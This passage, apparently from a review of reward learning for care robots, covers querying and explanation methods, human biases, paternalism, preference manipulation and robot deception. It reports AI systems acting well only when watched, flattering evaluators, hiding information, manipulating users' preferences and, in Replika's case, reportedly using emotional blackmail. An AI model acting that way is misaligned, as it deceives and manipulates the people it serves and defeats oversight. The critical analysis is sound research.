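Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this problem by changing the noisily rational model. The usual version has a single $\beta$ for how reliably a person chooses. Theirs has a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature, which represents how much attention the person pays to it. The probability of demonstrating a path $\xi$ is

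$$P(\xi \mid \mathbf{w}, \boldsymbol{\beta}) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\xi)\right).$$

Attention and weight enter this formula only as a product. A user who puts a weight of −5 on passing the laptop but gives it an attention of 0.1 produces the same demonstrations as a user with a weight of −0.5 and an attention of 1. If attention is zero, any weight fits the demonstrations.

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help. Observing a choice between routes B and C, which was the remedy for the distracted user in an earlier section, doesn't help either. That choice shows how carefully the user attends to time, but in this model the user may attend to time and not to laptops.

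### Finding the neglected feature and asking about it

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), identifies features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose a user carries the cup past the laptop five times, at heights of 10, 11, 10, 12 and 11 cm above the table and distances of 5, 30, 12, 45 and 20 cm from the laptop. The variance is 0.7 for height and 246 for distance, so the user was probably controlling the height but not the distance.

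Raw variances can be misleading because some features naturally vary more than others. ASQ therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. It uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variances.

Features irrelevant to the task will also vary, and asking about the fruit bowl would waste the user's time. The language model GPT-5.2 filters these out beforehand. Its instructions are to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it when in doubt. This filter suits common preferences better than personal ones. If a user has an unusual reason to care about where the fork is, the robot will never ask about it.

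Neither high variance nor the original demonstrations show whether the person neglected a feature or is indifferent to it. The robot therefore says that it is uncertain how to handle, for example, distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on this.

The robot then has two sets of demonstrations that it should interpret differently. For the original set, ASQ assumes low attention to the laptop and high attention to everything else. For the new set, it assumes the reverse. ASQ fits a single list of weights to both sets, so the laptop's weight comes mainly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mainly from the old ones. If the robot pooled the two sets without these assumptions about attention, the careless passes in the first set would count as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter, and the tilted cups in the second set would count as evidence that spilling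 doesn't matter.

### What happened when ASQ met real users

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated user gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features, then up to five more in response to the robot's questions. ASQ generally recovered the intended reward faster than a robot that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as one that knew from the start which features the user had neglected. Height above the table was a partial exception when it was the only neglected feature, because demonstrations that attended to the other three happened to do well on height too. The simulated users behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, but real users may not.

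Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm by hand. The researchers told them all four objectives, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to any of them. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each of three conditions. Depending on the condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table shows the average change in normalized reward, on a scale where the best possible score is 1.

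| What the robot did first | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature, with reweighting | +0.021 |
| Named the feature, without reweighting | −0.017 |

Only the full method helped, and the improvement was small. Naming the feature did no good unless the robot also reweighted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same reweighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that only the spoken question justifies the reweighting, because otherwise the robot has no reason to assume the person was attending to that feature. That seems right, but it means that much of the question's benefit came from changing how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, more than from improving the demonstrations themselves.

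One reason may be that the question was ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it how to work safely near the laptop, and others took the cup as far away as they could. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 with no guidance to 0.099 with the spoken question, while the average hardly changed. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Five participants preferred the question, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

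The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens after a wrong diagnosis. They also don't show whether ASQ recognises real indifference. A user who doesn't care about the laptop may well keep the cup away from it once the robot has mentioned it. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, which would be much less work than three more demonstrations.

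### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, uses the same diagnosis but has the robot ask the user for comparisons instead. The robot keeps its estimates for the features the user taught well, discards those for the neglected features, and assumes that weights on irrelevant features are near zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it follows the usual rule of asking the most informative question, it picks pairs of paths that differ in those features. In simulation, this method recovered 13% more reward than the standard one after five questions.

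The robot can also tell the user which feature to look at when comparing the two paths. In a study of 12 people, the corrected starting estimate and the spoken guidance each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. The guidance also lowered participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. These participants reported far less physical demand than the people who had guided the Franka arm (3.8 against 31.7), which matters for users who can't move an arm at all. Their overall workload was not significantly lower.

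However, guidance can be too narrow. When the user had neglected only one feature, simulated robots that kept directing the user's attention to it improved at first and then got worse. If the user considers only the laptop when answering, the robot can learn that distance from the laptop is good, but not how much height or tilt the user would give up for more distance. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

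If the robot wrongly diagnoses a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and needs several answers to recover it. The study avoided this problem by giving the robot the correct diagnosis.

### Letting a tester reject the explanation

ASQ can detect when a feature varies too much, but not when two features never vary separately. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver stops for a person crossing with two dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. At least four reward functions fit these recordings. The car might have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If it learned to stop only for people with dogs, it would drive correctly in every recorded situation but might hit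 a stray dog.

The same thing could happen in a home. If the laptop was open only when its owner was sitting at it, a robot might learn to keep coffee away from the laptop when the owner is there but not when it is unattended.

Mahmud and colleagues' method, REVEALE, has the robot explain its reward in a situation from the recordings, and has a human tester check the reasoning. The explanation consists of the reward and a number for how much each feature contributed to it. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, gives sample numbers for the person with two dogs:

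| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.25 |
| Dogs | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian and dogs together | 0.50 |
| Other object | 0.10 |

The car stops, which is correct, but a tester can see from its explanation that it gives little weight to dogs on their own, and can reject the explanation. The car then explains a different reward function that also fits the recordings, and the tester picks the better of the two explanations. REVEALE rules out every reward function whose explanation would be more like the worse one than the better one. It repeats these steps until the tester accepts the car's explanations for all the test situations. The tester has then found a fault in how the car would treat a lone dog without the car having to encounter one.

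### What the explanations reveal

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one natural explanation is the gradient, which is how much the reward would change if each feature increased slightly. For $R(s) = \mathbf{w}^T\phi(s)$, the gradient is $\mathbf{w}$, the list of weights. A tester who corrected a single explanation exactly would therefore give the robot the whole reward function, but a tester who could do that could also have entered the weights directly.

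Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations are random, each choice rules out half the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for more complex rewards, which would take a human tester a long time.

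A saliency map, another common kind of explanation, shows how strongly each feature affects the reward but not whether the feature raises or lowers it. With five features, up to $2^5 = 32$ reward functions can share the same map. Mahmud and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation in five simulated tasks where features that had always occurred together in training occurred separately, or where something new appeared. The table shows the average reward (higher is better).

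| Task | No explanations | Gradients, ranked | Saliency maps, ranked | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Without explanations, accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the complex ones, because further recordings contained the same coincidences. Gradients brought the robot close to the best possible score in four of the five tasks. Saliency maps worked where the robot only had to learn which feature mattered, such as the water rather than its location. In the dog task, the car did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations. The map correctly showed that dogs were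 important, but a tester would have approved it whether or not the car was avoiding dogs.

The experiments involved no human participants, and the theory assumes that the tester never makes a mistake. This assumption matters because, for weighted sums, REVEALE assigns zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with the tester's feedback, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the correct one. The 2024 paper proposes guarantees that account for the tester's accuracy, and plain-language explanations.

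### How well people understand an explained reward

Whether a family member could do the tester's job depends on how well people understand such explanations. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish explanations that describe features and weights from those that show behaviour, such as the robot's best and worst paths. They also propose four ways to measure understanding: asking a person to describe how the robot decides, to pick its features from a list and weight them, to predict which of several paths it would prefer, or to demonstrate what it would do. Someone might do well on the list task but still fail to predict the robot's behaviour, and being able to predict it presumably matters most to a person living with the robot.

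*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares many kinds of explanation in experiments. The more features a reward had, the less well people understood it and the more work they found it. Showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all the information increased their workload. Abstractions, which can combine several features into one broader concept, were the next most effective and reduced workload when the reward was complex.

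This is mildly encouraging for REVEALE, whose gradient explanations give direct information about the reward. But its examples have only a few features, and a household robot could have dozens. An abstraction such as "keeps hot drinks away from valuables" would be easier to check than 30 numbers, but it could also hide the kind of fault that REVEALE is meant to reveal, such as protecting the laptop only when its owner is present.

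### What the robot's report depends on

All these methods can fail if the feature the user cares about isn't on the robot's list. Suppose the robot represents only minutes, and considers just two rewards, −1 or +1 per minute. The user demonstrates route B to protect the laptop. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of that choice is 0.12 under the first reward and 0.0009 under the second. After two demonstrations, the robot is more than 99.9% sure that the user wants speed, and therefore route A. Each further demonstration of route B makes it more sure. It plans to take route A, calculates a regret of zero under nearly every sample, and reports that it has seen enough.

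ASQ wouldn't catch this, because it measures variance only in the features it has. A REVEALE tester might notice that the explanation doesn't mention the laptop, but every alternative the robot could offer would omit it too. A better clue is that the user takes route B every time, while the robot's favoured reward predicts it only 12% of the time. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites earlier methods that flag this sort of mismatch, where none of the robot's reward functions explains the human input well. The robot could then ask what it is missing, and a system like FLEX could turn the answer into a feature.

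The robot's model of the user also has to be roughly right. The robot that mistook the distracted user for someone who didn't care about the laptop would pass the stopping test with a calculated regret near zero, although its true normalized regret was 0.9. That user lapsed on 43% of trips, well above the 20% to 30% that the test tolerated in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable a person is before collecting demonstrations. That would help with random lapses, but not with someone who always demonstrates jerky movements despite wanting smooth ones.

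Finally, the report has to describe what drives the robot's behaviour. The stopping test meets this requirement well because it evaluates the policy the robot will follow. REVEALE explains the reward function, so a robot could pass and still behave badly if it plans poorly. The link between report and behaviour is weaker still if a language model writes the explanation, because the model can give a sensible reason that played no part in the decision. The robot in an earlier example, whose reward depends on the user's approval and then on speed, mentions the laptop whenever it explains why it took route B. A gradient of its reward function would show a large weight on approval and none on the laptop, but a tester who heard only the spoken explanation would have no reason to reject it.

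## Telling a user's interests apart from their choices

A robot can learn exactly what its user tends to choose, report it accurately and still serve the user badly. The noisily rational model allows only for random mistakes, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that many human errors are systematic. People misjudge very small and very large probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Someone may leave a walking frame in the corner every day because a fall feels unlikely, and the robot will conclude that they dislike the frame.

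Designers could build the known biases into the robot's model of the person, but nobody has a complete list. The robot could instead try to learn each person's biases along with their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows why this is hard. Suppose a man watches television every evening. He may like television and choose well, or he may hate it and reliably choose whatever he likes least. In the noisily rational model, the man who hates television has the opposite reward function and a negative $\beta$. Since

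$$e^{\beta R(i)} = e^{(-\beta)(-R(i))},$$

both descriptions give every choice the same probability, and no amount of behaviour can separate them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably help either. The robot has to assume something about how people go wrong. The paper suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would rule out the man who always picks what he hates. It would also let the robot give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

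### The charge of paternalism

Even if choices are such poor evidence of a user's interests, the usual objection to a robot that pursues those interests and disregards the user's choices is that it is paternalistic. In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) wrote about ethics for ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a companion robot for older people. They argue that adults are free to make irrational and even immoral choices within the law, and that it would be seriously unjust to choose for older people while letting younger people choose for themselves.

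This objection is strong against a robot that overrides its user, but weaker against one that only makes inferences. For example, a robot might infer that its user would be glad of more exercise and use that estimate to decide what to suggest. It would be overriding him if it switched off the television until he stood up.

Even inferring that a choice went against a user's interests is risky, because a designer who can dismiss one choice as a lapse can dismiss any choice they disapprove of. A robot therefore needs an explicit account of when choices fail to reflect a user's interests, and of what evidence would show that a particular choice does reflect them.

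### A model of temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, offer such an account for services that recommend films and videos. Each item $i$ has an *enrichment* $u(i)$, which is what the user really wants to get from it, and a *temptation* $v(i)$, which is its immediate pull. Both differ from person to person. The user picks the item with the highest choice score:

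$$C(i) = \lambda_C\, u(i) + (1 - \lambda_C)\, v(i).$$

The number $\lambda_C$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on enrichment when the user chooses an item. The user's later rating of the item depends on a feedback score $F(i)$, which has the same form but a different weight, $\lambda_F$. The model assumes that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

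Suppose a care robot offers a man a choice between an exercise video and television every evening. He gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when he chooses and 0.75 when he looks back. The table includes a third activity, which the robot hasn't offered yet.

| Activity | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise video | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| Television | 3 | 6 | 5.25 | 3.75 |
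| Dancing to old records | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

He picks television every time. A standard learner concludes that television is better for him, and may stop offering exercise altogether. A robot that also knew his feedback scores and both weights could recover the enrichment of each activity:

$$u(i) = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)F(i) - (1-\lambda_F)C(i)}{\lambda_F - \lambda_C}.$$

For exercise this gives (0.75 × 6.25 − 0.25 × 2.75)/0.5, which is 8, and for television it gives 3.

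The answer depends heavily on the assumption about the weights. Suppose a second man really does value television at 6 and exercise at 1. He is drawn to exercise by the wish to please his nurse, which we can score at 8 for exercise and 3 for television. He puts a weight of 0.75 on his own enjoyment when he chooses, but only 0.25 when somebody asks how his evening went. His choice and feedback scores are identical to the first man's. We can rule him out only by assuming that people are more sincere in their ratings than in their choices. That assumption is plausible for someone rating a film alone, but much less so for someone answering a robot that reports to a clinic.

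### What a robot should offer

Knowing what enriches someone doesn't settle what to suggest. The television is there whether or not the robot mentions it, so if the robot suggests only the exercise video, the man watches television and gets an enrichment of 3. If it suggests dancing, he dances and gets 6. Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full knowledge of the user, the best strategy is to suggest whatever gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round, allowing for the chance that the user does something else instead:

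$$P(\text{accepts } i)\,u(i) + \left(1 - P(\text{accepts } i)\right)\mathbb{E}[u(\text{alternative})].$$

Extra suggestions can harm the user. If the robot also offered online bingo, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9, bingo's choice score would be 7 and the man would play it instead of dancing.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment. When the alternatives to the service were tempting but poor, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. The strategy also did best in a test based on film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to simulate what people had been offered and assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone. These results show that the strategy works if people fit the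 model, but they don't establish whether real people do.

Anwar and colleagues reject the charge of paternalism because, they say, their system serves the user's own desires, and users could choose at the start between it and an ordinary recommender. Offering that choice is a good idea, and a care robot could do the same, but without the user's consent the defence is weaker. In one of their examples, the system suggests a video so untempting that a student who should be revising for an exam goes back to work. A robot that secretly offered dull programmes to get a man off his sofa would be manipulating him, even if he later felt better for it.

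### Stated goals, advance choices and regret

A robot can look for evidence when the television isn't already on. It can ask the man what he hopes to be able to do by the summer, have him choose on Sunday what to do the following Tuesday, or ask him on Wednesday whether he is glad about what he did. In the example, he chooses exercise over television whenever his weight on enrichment is above 0.5, so a modest increase in that weight on Sunday would reverse his choice.

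Such reversals are common. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan to wait for the better of two rewards when both are far off, but take the earlier one once it is available. Anwar and colleagues cite research by Milkman and colleagues on an online DVD rental service, where the films customers put on their lists differed from the ones they watched. One of Milkman's team ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched after four months, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight.

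No single answer is decisive, but the combination can be informative.

| Choice on Sunday | Choice on Tuesday | View on Wednesday | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Television | Wishes he had exercised | Temptation |
| Exercise | Television | Glad he rested | Something changed, such as a sore knee |
| Television | Television | Content | He prefers television |
| Exercise, when the nurse is there | Television | Content | He wanted to please the nurse |

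The sore knee shows why a robot shouldn't simply trust the earlier choice. On Sunday the man was less tempted, but he also knew less about how he would feel on Tuesday. The robot should also ask for his view after evenings of exercise, because if it asks only after television, it can only learn whether he regrets watching television.

The questions themselves influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Do you wish you'd looked after your heart?" and "Did you enjoy your programme?" would produce different records of the same evening. A man with dementia may not remember on Wednesday what he did on Tuesday, so the robot might have to ask him within minutes or rely on signs of enjoyment at the time.

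### Whose judgement counts

The only disagreement discussed so far is one man's with himself. In a home with a care robot, relatives and clinicians also have views, and the manufacturer has built some of its own into the default settings. Draper and Sorell propose six values for care robots and illustrate the conflicts among them with invented cases.

| Value | Meaning | A case where it is at stake |
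|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them | Louis, 75, plays online poker through his robot and often loses money |
| Independence | Acting on one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | Marie, 78, has the robot fetch her drinks, though her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen |
| Enablement | Having the means to achieve one's goals | The robot prompts Marie to walk to the window, which would help her leg ulcers heal |
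| Safety | Being able to avoid pain and harm | Louis doesn't want the robot to tell his family when he falls |
| Privacy | Pursuing one's goals unobserved | Marie tells the nurse she is moving more, and the robot's records could show otherwise |
| Social connectedness | Regular contact with friends and family, and safe ways to meet strangers | Frank, 89, says he is too old to join the online fishing forum his daughter suggests |

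They put autonomy first. The project's researchers then discussed the cases with 123 older people, family carers and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The groups mostly agreed that autonomy should come first, provided the person had the mental capacity to decide. Older participants tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail if nobody could find a compromise, while the professional carers were less willing to defer to those wishes.

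Safety was the main exception. In every group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis objected. Participants still wanted him to have time to get up first (one professional carer suggested 10 minutes) and some choice about whom the robot would contact.

People were also wary of persistent robots. All the groups accepted persuasion as part of caring, as long as the older person could refuse, but they doubted that a robot could persuade anyone. Draper and Sorell argue that a robot that only repeats itself may wear people down without changing their minds, which is closer to coercion. Yet participants in all the groups were willing to use subterfuge, which moral philosophers usually regard as undermining autonomy. The participants were considering imaginary people and a robot they didn't live with, so their answers may not predict what families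 would tolerate in practice.

Each party is qualified to judge different things. Marie's nurse knows how much raising her leg will help the ulcers, but has no special knowledge of what it's worth to Marie to put the leg down so that her cat can sit on her lap. Louis's daughters-in-law had to look after him for days after he lay on a cold floor for hours, so his falls are partly their business, but they have a much weaker claim over his poker. A manufacturer knows what the machine can do, but it isn't an authority on anyone's good and may profit from heavier use. Yet somebody has to choose the settings, and Draper and Sorell doubt that design alone can resolve these conflicts without the designers taking sides.

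Their own solution is to agree on the robot's purpose before it arrives. If Marie has agreed to a robot that helps her do things herself, it may decline to fetch her a drink, because the agreement takes priority over what they call "the lazy autonomous choice of the moment". One reason they give is that if she lets her abilities decline, relatives and taxpayers will have to meet the needs this creates. If she never cooperates, the funder may take the robot away.

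An agreement is a choice made in advance, so it has the same strength and weakness as the man's choice on Sunday. Marie may have agreed before she knew how much the walk to the kitchen would hurt, and she may have changed since.

### Preferences that move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food, so the assistant cannot respect both her earlier and her present wishes.

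The example becomes more troubling if the assistant helps cause the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of states, actions and rewards. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world:

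$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and a designer has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each step.

Suppose a woman needs groceries every week, and her robot can either walk to the shop with her or order a delivery. After a week with a walk, she likes going out, and after a week with a delivery, she prefers to stay in. Without the robot, she would have to go to the shop alone.

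| Option | Score if she likes going out | Score if she prefers staying in |
|---|---|---|
| Walk with the robot | 2 | −2 |
| Delivery | −1 | 3 |
| Go alone, with no robot | 1 | −3 |

Suppose a user initially likes to go out. If each week is scored by how she feels that week, ten weeks of walking total 20. Ten weeks of deliveries score −1 in the first week and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 26. A robot that maximises this total will choose deliveries and turn her into someone who stays at home, because that person is easier to please.

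### How training can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to it. A robot that maximised the sum of its user's daily ratings would also come close. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems with two reward functions, where the person can switch from the first to the second but not back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch if the person's long-run average reward after it is higher than the best average available without it.

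Planning less far ahead can help. In the grocery example, deliveries score higher than walks only when the robot plans for five weeks or more. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away and loses trust only later, so a far-sighted system may avoid it where a short-sighted one would not.

*Final reward* scores everything by the values the person holds at the end. It is even more permissive, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Deliveries score 30 and walks score 20. Deliveries score higher even over a single week, because the woman is glad of them after just one. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and developers reward the kind they prefer. A chatbot trained this way can do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

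Freezing the reward function avoids some of this but causes *lock-in*. A robot might learn its user's preferences in the first month and serve them from then on. If the woman had just spent a winter indoors when it arrived, it would order deliveries indefinitely and have reason to coax her back inside if she took up walking again. Retraining it every year might not help, because by then she would say she liked staying in.

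A frozen reward doesn't rule out changing the person either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he is miserable.

### Why a robot may have more influence than a screen

These arguments apply to any adaptive system. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) argues that robots are a special case because a physical body triggers people's responses to social influence. It cites studies in which people followed healthcare instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

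People often come to like what they have been doing, so a robot that changes a user's routine by adapting to the user may also change what the user wants. It could even make the user more predictable, and their wishes easier to anticipate. By the usual measures, the robot would then seem to be getting better at learning preferences.

The paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites mostly measured compliance or impressions, not lasting changes in what people wanted. Its claim that any change in behaviour produces new preferences is too strong. According to the evidence Kanwal and Tran review, choosing something changes people's later preferences mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Many people's preferences may be like this in their first weeks with a care robot, when it is collecting its first data, because they have never had to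 decide how often a machine should remind them to drink.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers can't prevent this influence and should govern it. They call their approach *constructive alignment*. It treats preferences as having four layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to values, all of which change and partly take shape through interaction. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five conditions:

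- Inner coherence limits how much the system sets the layers against each other, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a long-term commitment.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would object to the whole course of events when looking back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system shifts their preferences.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind their preferences don't, on average, get worse.
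- Empowerment under uncertainty makes the system keep more options open for the person when it is less sure what they want.

Bounded influence is the most specific to a system that learns. It compares the person's expected preferences at time $t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and caps the sum of the differences:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \le B.$$

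Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second cap limits the difference at each step.

The grocery example shows why one condition isn't enough. After ten weeks of deliveries, the woman endorses what the robot did, so it passes the test of reflective endorsement, just as it does under final reward. Bounded influence could catch it, depending on the baseline. The deliveries changed her a great deal compared with having no robot, but not at all compared with having a busy human carer who would also have ordered deliveries. And because the formula compares averages, it might show no influence for a robot that was equally likely to make her much keener on walking or much less keen.

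Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the distance measure, the caps or the method of estimating preferences, and they report no experiments. They also accept that doing nothing is the wrong baseline when someone's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. Their proposal is useful mainly as a list of what a designer would have to specify and measure.

### Which self should be the judge?

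Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards. The table applies each one to the grocery example over ten weeks, for a woman who starts out liking walks and for one who starts out preferring to stay in.

| Standard | Who judges | Begins by liking walks | Begins by staying in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her self in each week | Deliveries | Deliveries | Rewards making her easier to please |
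| Myopic | Her present self, one week at a time | Walks | Deliveries | Ignores all later effects |
| Initial | Her self when the robot arrived | Walks | Deliveries | Locks in early preferences |
| Final | Her self at the end | Deliveries | Deliveries | Ignores earlier objections |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the robot | Walks | One delivery, then walks | Can't credit the robot with improving on that course |
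| Constrained real-time | Her self in each week, if the robot leaves her preferences to develop as they would have | Walks | Walks | May leave the robot little to do |
| Privileged | One self that somebody selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | At most three deliveries | At most three deliveries | Often allows only inaction |

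Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, named for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy qualifies only if every possible self likes it at least as much as having no system. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. For the self who likes going out, going alone for ten weeks scores 10, and ten walks with the robot score 20. Each delivery in place of a walk subtracts 3, so three deliveries leave 11 and a fourth would leave 8, which is worse than going alone. The standard allows up to three deliveries but doesn't settle how many to order. It is also fragile, because if the woman enjoyed going alone even slightly more than going with the robot, nothing the robot did would qualify.

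When a user's values change, a designer might have the robot serve the user's reflective self, who knows more and has thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* regards this as a partial solution. It works when the change comes from learning, as when someone stops liking a food after discovering that it makes them ill. It doesn't settle what to do when a well-informed person's values change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, because neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed.

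The numbers alone can't determine whether the robot should encourage the change either. Those in the grocery table would also fit a man who dislikes his hearing aid in the first week and is glad of it from then on, with the hearing aid in place of the deliveries and managing without one in place of the walks. In that case, most people would want the robot to encourage the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story behind their own examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make objectionable influence look desirable.

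*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore proposes that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising any one self's preferences. A good assistant admits uncertainty, helps people make hard choices without deciding for them, and lets their values change without manipulating them. For the woman with the groceries, the robot might order a delivery in an icy week. After the third delivery in a row, it could mention that she used to enjoy the walk and ask what she would like to do. To do that, it would need a dated record of what she said she enjoyed before the deliveries began, as well as its latest estimate of her preferences.

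## Telling shared values from the appearance of them

A robot that reminds a woman how much she used to enjoy walking to the shop seems to value her independence. It may be acting on a good estimate of what matters to her. But she would hear the same reminder if its training had rewarded high ratings and she rated it higher on days when it mentioned the walks.

The values a robot displays can differ from its objective for ordinary reasons. A robot trained on approval learns to do whatever earns approval, which helps users only when they approve of what is good for them. A robot whose maker judges it by minutes of use will do best by keeping people occupied. Andriella and colleagues point out that in rehabilitation, such a robot may stick to exercises the patient already finds comfortable and avoid harder ones that are necessary. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception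 in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani cite evidence that Replika, a companion chatbot, has used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and get them to pay for upgrades.

A robot can mislead its user even if nobody intends it to. The team that chose to measure success by minutes of use may sincerely believe that lonely people benefit from company.

### Three kinds of robot deception

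Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, calls a robot's signal deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, and if this serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to somebody behind it. The signal can be speech, movement or appearance. Danaher then separates three kinds by what the signal is about:

- External state deception misrepresents the world, as when a robot says the pharmacy is closed and it isn't.
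- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks, as when it says "I missed you".
- Hidden state deception conceals something the robot does have. One example is a robot that turns its eyes away from the user while a concealed camera keeps recording.

In the first section, a robot carried coffee the long way round only while the user was watching. This behaviour is closest to hidden state deception, because the careful trips concealed what the robot was optimising.

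Danaher thinks superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all. He argues that nobody can inspect a partner's feelings directly, so everyone relies on behaviour. A different body or brain doesn't seem to override that evidence. Some people have much less brain tissue than usual but behave much like anyone else, and we take their feelings to be real. So if a robot behaves in every respect as if it cares, its user is entitled to treat the care as genuine. The checks are whether the robot does everything we would expect from someone who cares, and whether it does so consistently.

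This works less well as an account of a robot's objective than as an account of feelings. The user sees only some of the robot's behaviour, and a robot trained on approval may be consistent only in the part they see. There is also a written record of what the training rewarded. That record isn't conclusive evidence of the objective, because a robot can learn something other than what its designers meant to teach, but a user who relies on behaviour alone ignores it.

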